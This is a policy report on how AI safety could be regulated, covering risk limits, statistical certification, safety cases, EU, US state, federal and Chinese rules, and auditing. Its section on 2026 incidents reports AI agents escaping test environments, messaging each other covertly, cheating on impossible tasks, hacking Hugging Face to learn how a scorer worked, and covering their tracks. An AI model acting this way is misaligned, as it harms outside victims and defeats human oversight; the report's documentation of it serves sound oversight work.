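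A regulator could instead set a numerical limit on the risk of harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Unlike a capability threshold, such a limit would let people compare the risks of AI with those of reactors and dams.

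Nobody could demonstrate such a low risk by counting events, because the rule of three would require 30 million years of use without one. Any demonstration would have to rest on experts' estimates, which differ enormously. American nuclear regulators faced a similar difficulty and used their safety goals to judge their own rules rather than individual licences. An AI regulator could do the same by publishing a limit on risk and explaining why its capability thresholds should keep models below it. Experts could then dispute the explanation, which they can't do when a company chooses a threshold without giving a reason.

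**Statistical certification.** Levy and Perl proposed in April 2026 to adapt the aviation approach to AI. A public authority first decides how often a system may fail and the range of conditions that limit covers. They insist that the developer must not set the limit, because doing so means judging how much risk is acceptable. The developer then tests the system, which passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below the limit. An independent laboratory could repeat the tests, since they don't require seeing inside the model.

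Their example is a car's automatic braking system. The tester takes a photograph of a pedestrian and makes many slightly altered copies, with glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often one would be high enough to cause a mistake. Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score of 0.50 would cause a mistake. That is six standard deviations above the average, which happens about once in a billion times. The tester repeats this for many photographs and averages the results.

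The method can produce tiny probabilities from a few thousand samples because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, even far beyond any score the tester has seen. If very high scores are more common than that, the system is more dangerous than certified. General Electric's figure for failed reactor shutdowns had a similar weakness.

Levy and Perl test whether the scores fit the curve, and acknowledge that language models' scores often don't. In one check with random typing errors, their method estimated that a language model would answer correctly 94.44% of the time, while an exact count gave 94.61%. They call this highly accurate, and it is for many purposes, but the gap of 0.17 percentage points is 17 times a limit of one in 10,000.

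They also use Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that gives a margin of error without assuming much about the data, but they concede that it is very cautious. Applying it directly to a count of failures would require about 150 million trials without a failure to support a failure rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, compared with 30,000 by the rule of three.

The certificate wouldn't cover attackers, unfairness or conditions outside the agreed range, and the developer would need a new one after every major update. Levy and Perl reply that the tests are automatic and therefore easy to repeat, and that the method is still useful within these limits. Their reply is reasonable for a braking system, although they haven't yet certified a real one. Defining the range of conditions would be much harder for a general-purpose chatbot.

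A safety case lets the developer choose the evidence. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a frontier model. Its main claim is that the model can't cause a catastrophe, and it divides this into claims about particular abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Test results and reports from outside experts support each claim. The sketch also leaves a margin for better prompts and tools that might make the same model more capable over the following year, after which the developer has to write a new case. Reviewers assume the model is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

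Critics say safety cases give false assurance because it is hard to write a good one or detect a bad one. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), Verma and Williams found few published safety cases for AI in high-hazard industries, and the two they cite are about hypothetical systems. They doubt that traditional safety cases can provide the certainty that nuclear uses of AI require.

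Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument makes weak assumptions easier to find. A reviewer of Boeing's certification work, for example, could have asked for evidence that pilots would correct the fault in time. But the reviewer must have the expertise to ask for that evidence and the power to refuse approval without it. Britain's nuclear regulator, which relies heavily on safety cases, can withhold a licence until the operator writes a better case.

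Once a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks that ability. The developer will instead have to show that the safeguards hold or that the model won't misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably.

The best-known American example of a process standard is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Process standards don't specify how safe a model must be, so a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous one.

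In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite research that found Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima habitually overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while following formal procedures. They still think process standards can have force, because American courts may use them to decide whether a company was negligent. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio to receive storm warnings, even though most tugboats didn't carry one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo. By the same logic, an AI company that skipped an inexpensive test could be liable even if its competitors skipped it too. But a court can act only after the harm, which is too late for a catastrophe.

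A regulator could combine several of these standards. Statistical certification suits systems that do one job under well-defined conditions. For frontier models, a capability threshold could determine which developers have to submit a safety case, and the safety case would have to explain why the threshold is in the right place. This would give all developers the same duty, but reviewers would still have to judge each argument individually.

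### How good are the comparisons with reactors and aircraft?

Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz concluded that the comparison is useful despite large differences between the two technologies, because it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, examples of failed policies, and precedents for ambitious proposals. Writers on safety regulation within one country, the topic closest to the question here, were fairly optimistic that AI regulators could adapt existing methods. However, Hatz included only works that used the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so the sample leaves out people who considered the comparison and gave up on it.

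Özcan compared AI with four other industries and accepted that none resembles it in every important way. Some differences are political. For instance, private companies lead AI development, and governments don't share an alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima. These political differences make a common rule harder to negotiate but, unlike four others, don't affect whether anyone can show that a model is safe.

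AI lacks a long accident record. Nuclear engineers didn't have one in the 1950s either, but they could measure how often pumps and valves failed and combine the results. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, has no such parts with failure rates an engineer could look up. Researchers can prove mathematically how some very small networks will behave, but Levy and Perl report that this becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, far fewer than frontier models have.

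Engineers check aviation software against a specification, which lists what the software should do. Levy and Perl cite a finding that a failure of software certified this way has never caused a commercial airliner to crash. The 737 MAX crashes don't clearly contradict this, because the software did what Boeing had specified and the specification was dangerous. Frontier models are general-purpose, and nobody can write a complete specification for a model that answers questions on any subject. Aviation is a much better comparison for an AI system that does one job.

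AI also changes much faster than reactors or aircraft. American nuclear regulators could reassess their risk estimates in 1990 using 15 more years of data from similar plants. METR's study of Anthropic took about 11 weeks. The length of the longest tasks that models can manage has recently doubled every four months, and at that rate it would have grown by about half during the study. Anthropic finished training two new internal models in roughly the same period.

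Finally, developers hold most of the evidence. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its data but redacted parts of the report, which limited what METR could publish about the size of the acceleration. Özcan found that government institutes could test models only if developers volunteered them. Drug companies also hold most of the evidence about their products, but they must show it to the FDA before selling them. A legislature can't create an accident record for AI or slow down the science by asking for better tests, but it could give a regulator the same access to developers' data that the FDA has to drug companies' data.

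## How close are laws and international bodies to one AI safety standard?

China requires public chatbots to pass a government review before launch, though the reviewers look mostly for forbidden content. The European Union, California and, from January 2027, New York let companies release frontier models without approval, but require them to study the worst risks and disclose some of their findings. The US Congress has not passed a comparable law. International bodies have produced scientific reports and voluntary standards, none of which can keep a model off the market.

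### Two scientific reports

Two international groups of experts now assess the evidence on AI. The older one writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Experts nominated by about 30 governments and several international organisations comment on the drafts, and then Bengio and the writers he recruits decide what goes in. When researchers disagree, the writers describe the disagreement instead of voting on it, and contributors don't have to endorse every sentence.

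The United Nations General Assembly created the second group in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 candidates from an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, covers seven subjects, including the economy, security and child safety. The members warned that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the safeguards, and that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act. Their next report is due before a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. The panel introduces its findings jointly, which gives them weight, but governments can't see how many members had doubts.

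Neither group sets a standard, because governments told them not to. The safety report makes no policy recommendations, and the UN resolution asks for findings that are relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The panel's warning about late evidence, for example, is an argument against waiting, but the panel doesn't specify which precautions to take in the meantime. Avoiding prescriptions probably made it easier for so many countries to take part.

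Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be, because Bengio also introduced the UN report, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The United States, where companies train most frontier models, has distanced itself from both. It cast one of the two votes against the UN panel's members, and Time reported that it declined to back the 2026 safety report after supporting the first edition.

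### Who writes the technical standards?

| Document or body | Who writes | Who votes | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts chosen by the European Commission, after comments from about 1,000 participants | No vote on the text; the Commission and member states judged it adequate | Voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act |
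| European harmonised standards | Experts sent by national standards bodies | National standards bodies, with larger countries' votes counting for more | Regulators presume that a company following them complies with the law, once the Commission has cited them officially |
| ISO standards | Experts sent by national standards bodies | National bodies, one vote each | None, unless a law or contract refers to them |
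| NIST's risk management framework | Staff of the US standards institute, after public comment | Nobody | Voluntary |
| Network of government AI institutes | The institutes' own staff | Nobody | None |

The EU code, published in July 2025, is the closest thing to a binding standard for frontier models. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies that sign must examine four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. They must also decide and justify how much of each risk they would accept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way, and since August 2026 the Commission has been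 able to fine those that fail.

The code therefore specifies which steps a developer must take but lets each company propose its own limit on acceptable risk. Nobody has written down a common limit, though one might develop gradually through the Commission's decisions, since it can object to what companies propose.

Harmonised standards are meant for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and do not cover frontier models as such. The Commission first wanted them by April 2025, but the committee of national experts missed that date by a wide margin. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to support. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), from The National Law Review, gives the new dates as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A working group that includes everyone can delay a law if the legislature has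 promised companies a standard first.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) moved faster with a process standard. Its 2023 standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, calls for a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, and keep checking and improving its procedures. An outside auditor can certify that a company does this, but not that any particular model is safe.

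The network of government institutes most closely resembles the working groups that wrote aviation's common criteria. Ten members, including Britain, Japan, the United States and the EU, launched it in November 2024, and China is not among them. The members' staff have run the same tests on the same models to find out why laboratories get different results. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under voluntary agreements. A bill that two members of Congress drafted in June 2026 would have given the center a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The network's tests can lead to a common rule only if a regulator adopts them.

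### Three state laws

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers. It doesn't require an outside audit, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors.

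New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Before it took effect, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The two laws now have similar thresholds and both require a published framework, but New York's gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. The lawmakers who wrote the main federal bill consider it closely related to the other two.

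So far, the states have mostly copied one another. The existing differences are easy to manage, because a company that meets the shorter of two reporting deadlines also meets the longer one. Companies worry more about the requirements other states might add.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced their FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with four co-sponsors, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the act to June, probably because Obernolte and Trahan's 269-page discussion draft appeared on 4 June. They later split the draft into separate bills because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it whole.

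The bill covers any developer that has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Larger companies have the duties of smaller ones plus some of their own, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
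| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the government; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside body to judge continuously whether the risk is acceptable |

A developer counts as large only if it meets both tests, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on training but had nothing to sell would need neither a framework nor an audit. Its model could still cause harm before earning the laboratory any money.

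The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone with a weapon, by committing what would be a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. California's law uses nearly the same numbers. These thresholds set how severe an event must be, but not how unlikely it must be.

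For the largest companies, the bill answers the second question by weighing costs against benefits. The risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking account of how probable and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion, and the catastrophe it might cause would do $10 trillion of damage. One assessor puts the probability of the catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 5%:

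first assessor: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

second assessor: 0.05 × $10 trillion = $500 billion

The first would pass the model and the second would fail it. The break-even point is 1%, and experts' estimates of the worst risks from AI range from far below that to far above it. The American nuclear safety goals avoid some of this difficulty because they set a fixed limit that doesn't rise when electricity becomes more valuable, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

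The bill also doesn't say how to estimate the probability. An organisation that wants a licence to assess developers must propose its own tests and methods, and a new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, decides whether they are good enough. Two licensed assessors could therefore use different methods and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. This flexibility is appropriate while the science is young, and expert panels could advise the official on particular dangers. But the bill would create a common duty without a common standard of evidence, at least at first.

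The law could weaken over time because the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Suppose that training a model with a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ calculations today, and that better methods halve this number every year. After a year, a newcomer could build an equally capable model with exactly 10²⁶ calculations, which is no longer above the threshold. Only Congress could then bring such models back under the law.

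The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the government would have to justify the order. Developers could therefore proceed by default, and officials could suspend their work only with evidence of a present or impending catastrophe. Much of that evidence would come from the assessors, who would have to refer such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

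### Federal floor or federal ceiling?

As introduced, the bill bars states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Displacing state law with federal law in this way is called pre-emption. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

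Federal pre-emption can work as a ceiling, which blocks stricter state laws, or a floor, which allows them. Suppose the federal law requires an audit once a year and New York wants one every six months. New York could require the second audit only if the federal law were a floor. People in other states would then benefit from that audit too, because a developer usually sells the same model in every state.

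In November Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill as a minimum standard that would displace only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan, who has not introduced the new text, may go ahead without him.

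Supporters of a single national rule worry that differing state laws would be costly to follow and could contradict each other. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, contrasting uniform safety standards with a "fifty-state patchwork". At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade association, gave an example from online safety. Some laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting the information needed to do so. He also warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance was too hard.

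His first point is stronger than his second. A company can satisfy both a strict rule and a lax one by following the strict one, but it can't satisfy two rules that contradict each other. The existing frontier safety laws differ mainly in strictness, though, and they hardly affect small businesses, because few can afford to train frontier models.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covered the same debate, where the Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia argued that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He objected to freezing state laws even for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". The June draft had a three-year limit, but Trahan's summary of the July bill gives no end date. Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts settle any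 direct conflicts. Unions and advocacy groups had already objected to the June draft. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said state legislators had served as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled.

Fiefia conceded that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. If a model helps start a pandemic, it won't matter which state's law the developer followed. A national rule is therefore easier to justify for frontier safety than for deepfakes or fraud. This supports a federal minimum, but it doesn't explain why states shouldn't be allowed to require more. The best argument for limiting what states can require is that one state could impose a costly rule that adds little safety, and the whole country would pay for it.

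The timing of Trahan's rewrite fits Krasner's bargaining account. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House, so she no longer needs Republican votes to pass a bill there. Reports of the stricter version followed within weeks. The summer's AI incidents may have influenced her too, but whether the standard is a floor or a ceiling depends mainly on who holds power. She would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

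If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, somebody will have to reintroduce it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

### Bans, promises and presidential orders

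Some members of the next Congress want to go much further than the FRONTIER Act. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department for AI. The House version would pause the training and release of new advanced systems until the department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, and the head of the department would adjust that figure every year. This would be the strictest kind of restrictive default, because even training would have to wait.

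By contrast, the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models. An earlier order, from December 2025, directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the December order and that attorneys general in 22 other states objected. An executive order can pressure states, but only Congress or the courts can override their laws.

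On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court, but it is still useful as evidence of what companies will accept. After promising to have an outside audit, they would find it awkward to tell Congress that one is impossible.

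### China and the United States

China has regulated generative AI since August 2023. A company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must assess the service's security and register it with the authorities, who can delay the launch. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets numerical thresholds for some of these requirements. A company should test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse.

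This is a numerical outcome standard, which neither Europe nor the United States has for chatbots. It was feasible because unacceptable answers are common enough to count and the government decides what is unacceptable. It would do little to prevent the worst misuse, because a model that answered 5% of requests for help with a biological weapon would be very dangerous. China's voluntary safety framework lists loss of control and weapons among the risks of AI, so officials there share some of the concerns behind the American and European rules, but they haven't set comparable tests for those risks.

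In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China calls the dialogue simply an AI dialogue. The governments planned another exchange by November.

The two countries agreed to talk and to have a way of warning each other, but they did not agree on a test, a limit or a rule. Both still have a reason to want the channel, because if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, officials would need to find out quickly whether the attack was deliberate. They could use the channel for this while disagreeing about almost everything else, including whether superintelligence is close. A common safety standard would require much more of them, because each country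 would have to let somebody check its leading companies.

### Checking the companies' claims

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed how such checks could work within an industry. Outside auditors would examine a whole company, including its security, its decisions and the models it uses internally, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. The auditors would see confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on.

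The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, they see more confidential information and assess the company's risks as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet do the work that the top two levels require. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. An accord that promises "an external auditor" without naming a level could mean very different amounts of scrutiny.

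They also wanted auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and findings to lapse when those conditions change. An annual audit alone would not suit models that developers update within weeks. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, they proposed standard contracts, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they have a stake in the idea, but they acknowledged that auditing could turn into box-ticking.

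The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this approach. Its yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass if the government's minimum requirements were also weak. The continuous assessment of the largest developers addresses the harder question of whether the framework is good enough. An assessor can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be too dangerous, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives assessors a reason to be strict, although the developers would still choose and pay them. There was a similar worry about the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, although they had a closer tie to the company.

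Auditors also need to learn from each other's cases. Obernolte and Trahan co-sponsored a separate bill on how competition law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. Airlines once failed to share a warning that could have prevented a crash, and AI companies that fear an antitrust case have an extra reason to withhold warnings.

### What the rules have in common

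| | EU code and AI Act | California | New York | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | From January 2027 | Bill |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Safety framework | Sent to the regulator; public summary where needed | Published | Published | Published |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Within 72 hours | To the Commerce Department |
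| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Company describes any it uses | Company describes any it uses | Yearly audit; continuous assessment of the largest |
| Power to halt a model | Commission can restrict or recall it | None | None | Orders of up to 90 days, renewable |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for defying an order |

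All four sets of rules require a written safety framework and incident reports, and they increasingly rely on outsiders to check what companies claim. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told a conference in September that disclosure and outside audits had support from both large developers and safety advocates. These shared legal duties mostly concern process. Companies had begun writing such frameworks voluntarily in 2023, so the laws partly made compulsory what the leading developers already did. The agreement probably reflects both the influence of the specialists who first proposed the frameworks, as Haas's theory would suggest, and the small burden the rules place on the leading companies, as Krasner's would suggest.

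The thresholds are the easiest difference to remove, because lawmakers could change a number without anyone having to change their view of AI. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations falls under the European rules for systemic risk but outside all three American ones in the table. The power to halt a model is much harder to agree on, because officials would have to decide how much evidence is enough to justify a halt and who bears the consequences of a mistake.

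The fines also differ. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, for a single violation in California. The company therefore has less financial reason to follow California's rules.

Fines go to governments, and the rules in the table do not specify who compensates victims. From December 2026, Europe's new product liability law treats software as a product, so a person harmed by a defect in it does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. In the United States, Trahan's CLAIM Act and a separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Until Congress passes such a law, most American victims would have to rely on general law and often prove negligence. A developer's published safety framework could become evidence of what the developer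 knew and had promised to do.

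## Have the AI incidents of 2026 brought experts closer together?

The White House accord and several bills before Congress followed a summer in which AI agents repeatedly got out of their test environments and gained access to other people's computers. Companies responded by promising more outside scrutiny. But many experts had wanted that for years, and there is little evidence that experts who disagreed about the danger have changed their minds.

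### The July breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had relaxed some safeguards for the test and intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to cheat.

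OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

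Anthropic's models also got out of sealed tests and into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* reports that Google and Meta disclosed incidents too. In September, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's national healthcare database. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had meddled with three American government websites, though without breaching them. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

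The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had escaped their test environments or covered their tracks. The July breach was much larger and had a victim outside the company.

### Who investigated, and on what terms

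OpenAI investigated itself, with the security company CrowdStrike among its advisers. Separately, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They spoke to nine of its researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The three took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

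The two reports agree on most of what happened. Agents with impossible tasks rarely gave up, and they worked together to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. METR also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer would judge their answers, not to steal the answers, as is commonly believed. They had already worked out how to produce answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had found each one. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

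The causes are less certain. OpenAI thinks that its training had rewarded some complicated forms of cheating, and that agents learned to seek each other out by training on exercises where they were allowed to cooperate. METR didn't test this explanation, because the terms of its investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned fixes. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. Those agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled the investigators.

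METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It said this had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

METR has since published three more assessments of the companies' work, under quite different terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes METR's trial with Redwood inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, which overlapped with the breach investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might pursue aims nobody intended. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers AI that speeds up AI research.

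| Subject, and month of publication | What the reviewers could see | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| The July breach (August) | About 1,300 transcripts, over six days at OpenAI | OpenAI set the scope and could redact; METR could state whether anything important was missing |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents (October) | Internal code, documents and some staff | OpenAI allowed only a broad public summary and could redact it; the reviewers could not disclose redactions on their own |
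| Anthropic on misalignment (October) | The company's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact it, but removed nothing |
| Anthropic on automated research (November) | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |

Some disagreement remained even with better access. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

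### What each camp asked for

Within days of the attack, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted OpenAI to release more details. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to publish enough information for others to study the attack and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot".

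In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic then named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

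Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as its employees. Security professionals disagreed about how much this would achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork.

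Researchers worried about loss of control asked for more than access. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that he wanted independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Exame reported that month on a paper by more than 20 researchers that cited tentative projections that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Those projections are based on trends in what AI can do, so the July breach isn't evidence for or against them.

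The broadest coalition formed outside the industry. On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for mandatory standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in place. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. Unlike Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements, the letter gave a shared reason for its demands, that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Consumer and family-policy groups had therefore signed a letter making the central claim of the catastrophic-risk researchers. But the signatories are mostly advocacy organisations, and an organisation may sign a letter because it supports the demands, without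 believing every sentence.

Some specialists took a less dramatic view of the year's events. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial equipment from hackers, told the Senate hearing that AI was making familiar attacks on such equipment faster and easier rather than creating new kinds. He described an AI-assisted attack on a Mexican water utility that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. His account fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for strengthening ordinary defences, though it fits the July breach less well because the agents there exploited previously unknown flaws.

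### Shared demands and remaining disputes

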